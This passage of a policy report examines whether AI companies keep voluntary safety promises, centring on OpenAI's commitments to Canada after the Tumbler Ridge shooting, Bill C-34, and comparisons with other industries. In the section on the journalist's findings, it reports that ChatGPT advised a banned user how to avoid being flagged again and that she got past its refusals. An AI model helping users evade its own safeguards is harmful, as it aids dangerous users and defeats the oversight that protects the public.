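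### Whether anyone can hold OpenAI to its promises

OpenAI made these promises in blog posts, and could withdraw most of the features without breaking a contract with parents. But states can sue if its claims mislead parents. On 14 October 2026, a week after the institute published its findings, eight state attorneys general sued the company. They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, and the suits focus particularly on what it told parents, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Florida had brought a similar case in June. OpenAI has defended its protections as industry-leading, and the courts have not yet decided whether its claims were deceptive.

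OpenAI's caveats may help its defence. It said from the start that its safeguards were "not foolproof", and it has consistently described the alerts as covering a limited range of situations. Its failure to mention the waiting period is harder to defend, because a parent deciding whether to rely on the alerts would want to know about it. The New Mexico jury punished Meta partly for what the company had failed to tell users, though that verdict does not bind courts in other states.

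California's courts have grouped many of the private lawsuits against OpenAI to handle them together. Damages would compensate families for past harm, but the order the Raines are seeking could require OpenAI to keep specific safeguards for minors and let a court act if OpenAI removed them.

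## OpenAI's promises to Canada after the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026, OpenAI made a set of promises in a letter to the Canadian government after a mass shooting by a person whose ChatGPT account the company had banned. It had made its promises about teenagers to parents, mostly in blog posts, but ministers could demand details and threaten a law. A government institute has since gained access to OpenAI's procedures, but the public still has almost no evidence of whether the company kept its promises to Canada.

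### From the ban to the letter

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the account, and the company banned it after staff reviewed it. OpenAI did not alert the police because, as O'Leary later explained, it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The Wall Street Journal reported that some of OpenAI's safety staff had wanted to alert the police, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). The company's leadership decided that the chats did not meet its threshold, according to *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026).

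On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, who was 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home, and five students and an educator at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed herself. OpenAI told the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) about the account only after the shooting. Once the shooter's name was public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for spotting returning users had missed.

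A report in June might not have prevented the shooting. The law professor Robert Diab points out in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that the police already knew the shooter well. Officers had responded to several mental-health calls at her home and had seized firearms there, which their lawful owner then petitioned to get back. But the police did not have the chats, which might have changed how they judged the danger.

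Federal ministers met OpenAI on 24 February and complained that it had brought no action plan. They gave it a chance to produce one before considering legislation, according to Global News' *AI minister wants more clarity on OpenAI’s changes after Tumbler Ridge* (2026). O'Leary's letter to Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence, followed two days later.

### Five promises in February and three in March

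The most important part of the letter was about when OpenAI reports users to the police. O'Leary wrote that the company had made its criteria more flexible several months earlier. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before reviewers could treat the risk as imminent, and mental health experts now helped with difficult cases. Under these criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June. OpenAI had therefore already made the main change, and its new promise was to "continue strengthening" the criteria with Canadian officials and experts.

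O'Leary also promised that OpenAI would give Canadian police a direct contact, improve referrals to local crisis services, better detect banned users who open new accounts, and periodically review the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence.

Solomon replied the next day that OpenAI had not provided "a detailed plan for how these commitments will be implemented in practice." On 4 March he spoke by video to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of what Altman agreed to was already in the letter, but *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (Global News, 2026) lists three additions that Solomon announced. OpenAI would write a report on its new systems for identifying high-risk offenders and repeat violators. It would assess how to involve Canadian experts in reviewing high-risk cases. It would also apply its new criteria to cases it had flagged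 in the past, and report to the RCMP any that it should have referred.

| Promise | Deadline | Measure of success | Named recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen referral criteria | None | None | None, though OpenAI would work with the government |
| Set up a direct police contact | None | The contact exists | Canadian police |
| Refer users to local crisis services | None | None | Users whose location OpenAI knows |
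| Detect banned users who return | None | None | None |
| Review flagging thresholds | Only "periodically" | None | None |
| Report on new detection systems (March) | None announced | The report exists | The Canadian government |
| Assess how to involve Canadian experts (March) | None announced | None | None |
| Review past cases (March) | None announced | Every case that meets the new criteria goes to the police | The RCMP |

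Solomon's complaint was fair, because OpenAI could at least have said when it would have a plan. It has accepted deadlines in another Canadian case. OIPC Alberta reports that it and other Canadian privacy regulators found that the initial development of ChatGPT had broken privacy laws. OpenAI then agreed to complete a list of steps within six months, including confirming to the regulators that it had protected retired datasets, according to Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws*.

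The review of past cases is the most valuable of the eight promises. If OpenAI relaxed its criteria several months before the letter, it probably did so before the shooting. If it had then rechecked old bans against the new criteria, it might have reported the shooter's account in time.

This promise also has the weakest confirmation. OpenAI told the technology news site BetaKit that Altman had discussed stronger referral criteria with Solomon, but did not specifically confirm that it would apply them to past cases (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*). The public therefore has only the minister's account of what Altman agreed to.

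### The Canadian institute's unpublished review

Solomon asked the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body, to examine OpenAI's model and advise his office. On 10 April he said the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report, and he promised "accountability" (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*).

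Eight months later, neither the report nor its findings appear to be public. The institute may have finished the report and sent it only to the minister. That could help him negotiate with OpenAI, but it would not let anyone else check whether OpenAI kept its promises.

The institute's access is still unusual: no outsider appears to have seen FoloToy's audit of its talking bear, for example. But a protocol describes only what staff should do when the software flags a conversation. To learn what they actually do, the institute would have to check a sample of real decisions or test the reviewers with invented cases. OpenAI's claim that it would now report the shooter's account is weak evidence of what staff do, because it is easy to be sure about a case once the outcome is known.

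The institute could keep OpenAI's exact criteria secret and still publish how many decisions it checked and how often it disagreed with the company.

### What a journalist found in the shooter's chats

On 24 September, Mark Follman of the American magazine Mother Jones published the first public description of what was in the shooter's two accounts, after reviewing "significant portions" of the chats. According to Vennavally-Rao's summary of the article, the shooter used the second account to tell ChatGPT about the ban. ChatGPT explained the reason for it and suggested how to avoid being flagged again. It refused some later requests, but she found ways around the refusals.

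Follman asked OpenAI whether its systems had ever flagged the second account, and the company declined to answer. Without an answer, outsiders can't tell whether the software failed to recognise dangerous conversations, or whether it flagged the account and staff either missed the danger or decided not to act. O'Leary's promise to detect returning users addresses neither problem.

She also did not promise to stop ChatGPT from helping users evade its safeguards. She wrote that OpenAI's models should respond appropriately to people "pursuing prohibited behavior", but the specific commitment that followed was about local helplines. OpenAI may not have known in February what the second account contained, or it may have preferred not to draw attention to the account. Either way, the company could keep all five promises in the letter without fixing one of the most serious faults that Follman reported.

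### How the promises stand in December 2026

The promise of a direct police contact is the easiest to keep and to verify, because the RCMP could simply confirm that the contact exists. Neither the RCMP nor OpenAI appears to have confirmed it publicly. Even if the contact exists, it only speeds up reports that OpenAI decides to make.

OpenAI says it has made some changes to its criteria for referring people to the police. It has also published the number of referrals it has made and plans to release a Community Safety Report. But the number doesn't show whether OpenAI referred the right people, and no outsider has published an assessment of the criteria's effect.

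Anyone in Canada could test the promise about local crisis services by describing distress to ChatGPT and checking whether the services it suggests are nearby and open. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT often left out crisis hotlines, which is discouraging, but that finding concerned teenagers' accounts and didn't measure whether Canadians received local help.

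OpenAI says it has improved its detection of repeat violators, but there is no public evidence of how well the new system works. This promise is unusually hard for outsiders to retest because a tester would first have to get banned for violent conversations, and OpenAI might then report the tester to the police. The Canadian institute could run the test safely with OpenAI's cooperation, by creating accounts for invented offenders and counting how many return after a ban.

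There is no public evidence that OpenAI has reviewed its flagging thresholds, involved Canadian experts in high-risk cases or rechecked past cases. The report on its detection systems may be among the documents the institute has seen, but nobody has said so. The most useful missing figure is the number of past cases that met the new criteria. It would help show whether the shooter's case was a rare exception or the old criteria had missed many people whom OpenAI now considers dangerous.

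Outsiders can't tell whether any of these measures will last, because they have never seen them and wouldn't notice if OpenAI dropped one. None of the promises is enforceable on its own terms. Solomon's main sanction was the threat of a law, and he said in April that OpenAI must "protect our children or the hammer comes down."

### The privacy cost of reporting more users

Keeping a promise to report more users to the police can also do harm. People use chatbots to write crime novels, play violent games and vent about people they are angry with. Diab argues that a company can't reliably tell such conversations from real threats. An AI company usually has only a person's words to judge by. Professionals who assess threats also consider the person's psychiatric and criminal history and access to weapons, and they still find threats difficult to assess.

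Because attacks are rare, even an accurate system would mostly flag harmless people. Suppose 10 million people use a chatbot and ten of them are planning an attack. A system that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every thousand other users would produce about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in a thousand of the people it flagged would be dangerous. Staff could dismiss most of the false alarms, but they would have to read the private conversations of thousands of innocent people to do it.

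A mistaken referral can send police to the home of someone who was writing a story or having a bad week. Diab also warns that people who expect a chatbot to report them will stop confiding in it. Some of them may have nobody else to talk to, and a chatbot can't refer people to a crisis line if they never mention the crisis. Police would also have to investigate the referrals, which takes time from other cases.

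Referrals also face a constitutional objection. Hannaford (2026), writing for the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian campaign group, argues that they may give the police private messages that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain. He cites a 2014 ruling by Canada's Supreme Court that the police need a warrant for an internet customer's details even if the provider would hand them over voluntarily. The police had asked for the information in that case, so a court might treat a company's unprompted warning differently. That distinction would be weaker if a law required the company to give the warning.

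Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that people would be reluctant to let Google monitor their emails and report on them, and that he saw no significant difference with a chatbot. Technology commentator Amber Mac replied that chatbots are designed to be agreeable and persuasive. Her point has some merit, because an email service doesn't answer the person writing, whereas ChatGPT reportedly gave the shooter advice. But this supports making the chatbot safer more than it supports reporting more of its users.

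There is also a serious case for compulsory reporting, since Canadian law already requires doctors to report suspected child abuse and banks to report suspicious transactions. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, wants a national threshold for reporting planned violence, with consequences for companies that ignore it. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, says he considers it unacceptable for companies to decide alone whether to report. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, thinks such a law is possible but that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable", according to The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026).

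One compromise would send reports to an independent body of threat-assessment experts, who would pass on only the credible ones. Diab accepts that this could reduce needless police visits, but the company would still have to scan everyone's conversations. OpenAI already does that, since its software found the shooter's account in 2025, so the compromise would reduce users' privacy less than it might seem.

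The privacy objection is strongest against a law that punishes companies for missing a threat but not for reporting harmless people, because it would push them to report every doubtful case. The objection also applies to OpenAI's voluntary changes, because the company relaxed its reporting criteria without publishing them, so users can't tell what might lead to a report. Diab prefers voluntary standards that companies work out with the government, police and health professionals. This approach may well produce better criteria than a hurried law, but only if someone checks how companies apply them and counts false alarms as well as missed threats.

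### What Bill C-34 would require

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026. The government argues in *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* that voluntary action has not kept pace with online harms. The bill would regulate social networks and AI chatbots and create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission.

Chatbot companies would have a "duty to act responsibly" with three parts. They would have to reduce the risk that a chatbot communicates harmful content, such as content that incites violence. They would also have to reduce the risk of harmful behaviour by the chatbot, which includes posing as a human or a doctor and encouraging violence or suicide. Finally, they would need a crisis protocol under which the chatbot immediately interrupts the conversation and directs the user to a suitable crisis service if the user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously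 harm themselves or someone else.

*Everything All At Once* (Geist, 2026) quotes the wording, which requires the service to be available at that moment and to let the user talk to a person. The requirement is much more precise than O'Leary's promise about local helplines, and a tester could check it in a few minutes. It might not stop a determined attacker, who can ignore the referral or avoid stating an intention.

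The bill would require each company to publish a digital safety plan disclosing the criteria it uses, "if any", to decide when to notify police, as well as the number and circumstances of its notifications. It would not require companies to report anyone, and a company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so. A later review, which Geist puts at five years, would recommend whether to make reporting compulsory. Geist supports this approach. It partly addresses the privacy objection, because the public would see how much companies report before Parliament decides whether they should report more.

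The regulator could impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026). Each day of a continuing violation would count separately. For the most serious offences, a court could fine a company up to C$20 million or 5% of revenue. These limits are about half those in an earlier bill that never passed, but far more than OpenAI risks by breaking a promise in a letter.

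The bill would turn only some of OpenAI's promises into legal duties. OpenAI would have to make the promised referrals to crisis services and disclose its criteria for referring cases to the police, though it could choose those criteria. The bill's chatbot duties do not specifically require a company to keep banned users out, recheck past cases or give the police a direct contact.

### Critics and delays

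British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of the "clear national reporting threshold" her province had asked for (Government of British Columbia, 2026). Hannaford objects that the bill goes too far, because the crisis protocol forces companies to monitor every conversation and the penalties will push them to disclose more to the police than they need to. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist, wants more action on chatbots' tendency to agree with their users (rdnewsNOW, *AI safety advocates say bill a good first step on regulation*, 2026).

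Much of the bill's effect depends on rules that nobody has written yet. Its definition of a chatbot covers any system that can simulate a sustained human relationship. Geist thinks this would include ChatGPT, but the cabinet could later exempt some kinds of system. Hannaford cites Geist's estimate that the bill leaves about 50 significant decisions to the cabinet or the regulator.

The bill containing the chatbot duties would also ban social media accounts for under-16s, a far more contentious measure. By 5 December the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026). The government has a majority, so the bill will probably pass in some form. But *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) reports that an opposition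 MP told the House that, by the government's own estimate, setting up the regulator and writing the rules would take another 12 to 18 months or more. The duties may therefore not apply until 2028, two years after the shooting.

### The lawsuits and the inquest

OpenAI also faces lawsuits for failing to alert the police, though it is uncertain whether current law required it to, according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026). Altman has apologised for the failure, but that doesn't settle whether the company had a legal duty. The lawsuits concern what OpenAI did before the shooting, so a win for the plaintiffs would not in itself make the company keep its later promises. The lawsuits could still produce evidence about why OpenAI decided against a referral and whether it flagged the second account.

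British Columbia's chief coroner has announced an inquest that will consider AI's role in the shooting. The inquest could put the same questions to OpenAI without having to decide who should pay. Sharma has said she hopes the company will take part.

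## What studies of many voluntary promises have found

Single cases like Tumbler Ridge can't show how often companies keep their promises. Studies that compare many firms give a better idea, but most of the promises they cover did not follow an incident. Companies usually made them because a government asked or because their industry wanted a better reputation. A company facing criticism after an incident may try harder to keep its promises, or it may promise more than it can deliver, so these studies are only a rough guide to post-incident promises.

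### Sixteen AI companies and eight commitments

Sixteen companies signed the White House Voluntary Commitments, fifteen in 2023 and Apple in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Four researchers searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 and gave a point wherever they found enough evidence.

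The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple did worst with 13%.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-made sound and images so that people can recognise them | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can and can't do | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share safety information with governments and other companies | 53% |
| Test models by attacking them ("red-teaming") | 35% |
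| Help address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders for reporting flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

The 92% figure is inflated because companies whose models produce no sound or images automatically got full marks. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who has them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The paper gives two averages for protecting weights because its text and tables disagree on whether Palantir scored zero or full marks, but this commitment ranks last with either average.

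All sixteen companies publicly described their models' capabilities, which also helps promote their products. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government.

### How the scoring treats silence

If the researchers found no public evidence, the company got no point. But only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company with excellent security that it never describes scores the same as a company with no security. Some companies may have good reasons for not disclosing how they protect their weights, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough for two of the three points.

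The scoring can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step because "protecting children" was too vague for a stricter test. Fifteen months after the study's cut-off date, the New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled young users about the risks.

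Bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws, show the same problem. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch said that OpenAI's bounty excluded problems with its models, and that Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. He thought these programmes arguably still complied because the commitment was loosely worded. The later study gave OpenAI and Microsoft full marks for bounties. The programmes may have improved since, or the assessors may have read the commitment differently. The study's two scorers disagreed at first on about a quarter of their 480 decisions, so small differences between companies mean little.

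The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership may help companies keep their promises, since the forum publishes guidance on meeting such commitments. But its members are also leading developers of the kind of model the commitments were about, and they probably have more staff to write public reports. Most members also got a point for membership itself, because one question asks whether a company belongs to a body that shares information about risks, but this accounts for only about three percentage points of the gap.

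The study also didn't measure what companies were doing before they signed. A company that was already testing its models in 2022 got the same credit as one that started because it had signed, so the scores can't show how much the commitments changed companies' behavior.

### The AI Safety Index and the weakened pledges

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and assesses how safely companies develop AI, whether or not they promised to. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, mostly from public documents. They also sent each company a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the areas they knew best.

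Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C and Meta with a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI had scored 83% in the White House study, but the two results are consistent because a company can keep most of its promises and still get a poor grade if those promises were modest.

The finding most relevant to promises is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their systems came close to specified danger levels. Anthropic, for example, had replaced a commitment to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. These pledges did not last, although no company had to break one openly. A company that rewrites its pledge before reaching the danger level avoids having to either pause or break the pledge.

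One reasonable argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone bears the whole burden, and a less careful company may take the lead. But if each company promises to pause only when the others do, they can all keep their promises without anyone pausing. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed a joint pause across several countries, but their proposals don't define what would trigger it or who would decide.

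Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu, were among the companies that pledged at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to develop frameworks for managing severe AI risks. The index also found that neither had published one two years later, though both still got some credit in it for signing.

Mistral told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the index penalises open models, whose users can adapt them and add their own safety controls. This is fair for some headings. For example, a company that releases its weights can hardly stop users from retraining a model to remove its safeguards. But it doesn't explain the missing framework, because a company can publish its plans for managing risk whether or not its models are open.

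Axios also points out that several of the experts are prominent critics of how companies develop advanced AI. The grades average the experts' personal judgements, and each expert could weigh the evidence under each heading as they saw fit. One heading covers whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another covers whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Endorsing that call shows agreement with a policy rather than safe conduct, though a single heading can't have moved the overall grades much. The finding about pause pledges depends less on the panel's opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a company's policy.

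Like the White House researchers, the institute can't observe what happens inside the companies and has to assume their official reports are true. The previous edition, which Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, covered eight companies. OpenAI's grade has since fallen from a C+ to a C and xAI's from a D to an F, but the institute also added two headings and one expert, so small changes in grade may not reflect changes in conduct.

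### Responsible Care: the chemical industry after Bhopal

The evidence from older industries is better, because some governments measured what companies did as well as what they published. The closest case to a post-incident promise is Responsible Care, an American chemical industry programme. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The whole industry's reputation suffered, because most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association adopted Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

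The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not require specific results. For instance, a company had to work on reducing its waste but could choose by how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and no outsider had to check. A decade later the association, whose approach one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had not expelled any company for falling short.

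King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. Since 1987 American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the federal government. The researchers used these reports for 3,606 chemical facilities up to 1996, and weighted each pound released by its toxicity. They then compared each facility's releases with an estimate of what a facility of its size and type would normally release. This let them compare members of the programme with similar companies outside it.

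Companies that joined the programme polluted more, for their size and type of business, than those that did not. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members. Some comparisons suggest that members improved more slowly, but this result disappeared when the researchers accounted for lasting differences between companies, so the researchers warn against concluding that the programme did harm.

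The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the decade. Only the comparison with non-members shows that it would be a mistake to credit Responsible Care with this improvement. AI companies' progress reports rarely allow such a comparison, which is a good reason to be cautious when a company credits its own pledge with making its products safer.

Although Bhopal was an accident, the researchers measured routine pollution, because serious accidents are too rare to compare. Responsible Care may therefore have prevented some accidents without affecting these figures. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

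### Free riders inside and outside a programme

The researchers' explanation is free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit without paying for it. Suppose an industry has 100 companies, and each can spend $1 million on safety. Each company that does so improves the industry's reputation, which brings in $3 million shared equally among all 100. If they all spend, each gains $3 million at a cost of $1 million. But a company gets back only $30,000 from its own $1 million, so it does better by leaving the spending to the others, and if they all reason this way, nobody spends anything.

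A company can free ride by staying out of the programme. Nash notes in a study of trade associations' environmental codes that firms enjoy many of the benefits of an association's work without joining. A company can also free ride by joining and doing nothing, which does more damage to a promise because membership makes careless companies look like careful ones. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) treats both kinds of free riding as basic problems for any industry that tries to regulate itself.

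The Responsible Care data fit this explanation but don't prove it, because nobody observed why companies joined. Heavy polluters may have joined to hide behind the programme's good name, or because they had the most to learn from it.

By 2002 the industry had replaced the programme's old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had a direct role in improving the programme. If so, outside research helped bring about improvements that years of self-assessment had not.

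### Inspection pressure

The American nuclear industry set up its own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. It had fewer members than Responsible Care, and they competed less with one another. A government regulator also backed it. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

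A single industry can't show which of these differences mattered. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) made a broader comparison of American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to policing their own compliance with the law. Facilities were more likely to keep this commitment if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment.

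These two results are compatible. A company that volunteers probably has some wish to comply, and regular inspections keep it committed when managers get busy. A company that makes a promise to escape a penalty has what it wanted once the authorities accept the promise. This is discouraging for some post-incident promises, such as the one OpenAI made to Canada days after ministers had raised the possibility of legislation.

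Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep their commitments, so self-regulation seems to work worst for the companies that most need to change. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

These are correlations too. Regulators don't choose at random which facilities to watch, and facilities that expect inspectors may differ from others in unmeasured ways. The commitments also concerned existing legal duties, so an inspector who found a violation could impose a penalty. Inspections might have less effect on an AI company that has only made a voluntary promise.

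### The carmakers' pledge on automatic brakes

The best evidence in favour of voluntary promises comes from cars. Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes if the driver doesn't react to an imminent crash. In March 2016, twenty carmakers with more than 99% of the American market pledged to make it standard on virtually all new cars by September 2022. No single crash had prompted the pledge. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, negotiated it with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. According to IIHS (2016), NHTSA estimated that a regulation would have taken three years longer.

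All twenty automakers kept their promise on automatic emergency braking. IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) reports that half of them had met the target by 2020, while five still fitted the brakes to fewer than half of their vehicles. In the final year before the deadline, General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Porsche each went from between 70% and 75% of their vehicles to at least 96%, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023).

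In 2024 NHTSA issued a rule that makes automatic emergency braking compulsory from September 2029, six years after the last carmakers met their voluntary pledge to install it. But Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, write that litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration have left carmakers unsure when the rule will take effect, and in what form.

The voluntary route was faster partly because the pledge required much less than the rule. A car travelling at 25 miles per hour could pass the pledge's test even if it hit the obstacle at 15. NHTSA's 2023 proposal for the rule would have required cars to avoid hitting another vehicle at up to 50 miles per hour and to detect pedestrians in the dark.

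The target for heavier vehicles also became easier to meet. In 2016 the carmakers promised to fit the brakes to virtually all trucks between 8,500 and 10,000 pounds by September 2025. By 2023 IIHS was describing the goal as fitting them to 95% of all the vehicles a company made, including the heavier ones. General Motors already met that goal, although only 6% of its heavier vehicles had the brakes.

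IIHS expected the pledge to prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025. IIHS helped negotiate the pledge, so it has an interest in the result, and the carmakers supplied the production figures. Many carmakers would have fitted the brakes without a pledge, since safety ratings rewarded it and four companies had reached the target by 2019. But the late surge by the slowest companies is hard to explain without the deadline.

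### What the kept promises have in common

The braking pledge avoided most of the problems that weakened Responsible Care. It set a numerical target, a deadline and a test. Each carmaker's progress was published every year, so people could see which companies had fallen behind. Almost the whole market had joined, so few rivals could save money by staying out. NHTSA was also working on a rule, and the carmakers knew that the rule might be stricter if the pledge failed.

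Cost probably matters as much as any of this. Carmakers could advertise the brakes, which were a proven technology, and pass the expense on to buyers. An AI company that pauses development gives up revenue and perhaps its lead, and gets little it can sell in return. Similarly, in the White House study, every company described what its models can do, which is cheap and attractive, but few could show that they guard against theft by their own staff. However, none of these studies measured what keeping each promise would have cost, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

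Companies may appear to keep visible promises more often partly because those promises are easier for researchers to confirm. Anyone can find out whether a new car has automatic brakes, but outsiders can't see how a laboratory protects its model weights. King and Lenox found that companies with well-known names were more likely to join Responsible Care, but joining did not make them improve any faster.

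The evidence for inspection is stronger than the evidence for cost or visibility, because Short and Toffel compared many facilities under the same law. A regulator could test the effect of inspection properly by randomly choosing which companies to inspect after they make a promise, and comparing how many inspected and uninspected companies keep their promises.

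## How to record, track and test a company's promises

To check whether a company kept a promise, someone has to write the promise down and revisit it after the deadline. With AI companies, this mostly happens when a journalist or campaign group takes an interest. Two American transport agencies track promises routinely, and a register of AI promises could use much of their method.

### Following up safety recommendations

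The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents and recommends changes to manufacturers, operators and government agencies. It has issued more than 15,800 recommendations since 1967, according to its *Safety Recommendations*. Like a consumer group asking an AI company to fix a chatbot, it has no power to enforce them.

The NTSB gives every recommendation a public status, and its *Status Explanation* defines the possible statuses. A new recommendation is open and awaiting a response. If the recipient describes a suitable plan, the recommendation stays open with an "acceptable response". The board closes it as "acceptable action" only when the recipient reports that the work is complete. Other statuses cover recipients that solve the problem differently, refuse or never reply.

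These codes separate plans from finished work and show when a company has not replied. In 2017 the NTSB sent recommendations to six carmakers about driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot. Five replied saying what they would do, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*. Krisher (2021) reported in *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* that Tesla had still not replied four years later. The NTSB's chairwoman could do little more than complain in a letter to Elon Musk, but she could show which company had not answered.

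In 2025 the NTSB closed 67 recommendations as acceptable and nine as unacceptable. The acceptable share, 88%, excludes recommendations that are still open, and closing one usually takes several years. In 2017, for example, the NTSB asked the Department of Transportation to define the data that investigators need after a crash involving an automated vehicle. It closed that recommendation as unacceptable in 2026 and replaced it.

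The system's main weakness is that the NTSB usually closes a recommendation based on what the recipient reports. After a seaplane crash killed ten people in Washington State in 2022, the NTSB found that a missing lock ring had let part of the tail controls come apart. It closed three recommendations in April 2026, after the manufacturer rewrote its maintenance manual and sent operators a notice. The manufacturer did what the board had asked, but that doesn't show that mechanics follow the new manual.

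A closed status also doesn't show whether the measure lasts. To check, the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, sent questionnaires to nine organisations about 22 recommendations it had closed. It limited the survey to nine because federal rules require special approval for surveys of ten or more. According to CSB's *Fiscal Year 2020 Closed Recommendations Follow-Up Report* (2022), 15 of the 18 recommendations it received answers about were still in effect. Chevron declined to answer about the other four. If all four had lapsed, the share still in effect would be 68% rather than 83%. The count of 15 also relies on what the organisations told CSB.

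### Counting repaired cars

After a recall, a manufacturer must report how many products it has repaired, every quarter for two years and then once a year for three. To measure how much of the recall is complete, NHTSA divides the number repaired by the number recalled, leaving out vehicles that have been, for example, exported, stolen or scrapped.

The record for a single recall can be simple. In 2025 Tesla recalled 91 vehicles because a faulty part could stop the horn from sounding. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V172* (2026) gives the total repaired as 19 in the first report, then 43, 53, 61 and 66. Anyone can work out from these totals that Tesla still had 25 vehicles to repair a year after the first report.

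Manufacturers often repair a smaller share of the vehicles in larger recalls. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) found that major manufacturers had repaired 62% of the vehicles they recalled between 2018 and 2022 by the fifth quarterly report. The share was roughly 80% when owners could get the repair within 60 days, but about 50% when they had to wait more than a year. The equivalent figure for ChatGPT's parental alerts would be the share of teenage accounts linked to a parent, which OpenAI has not published.

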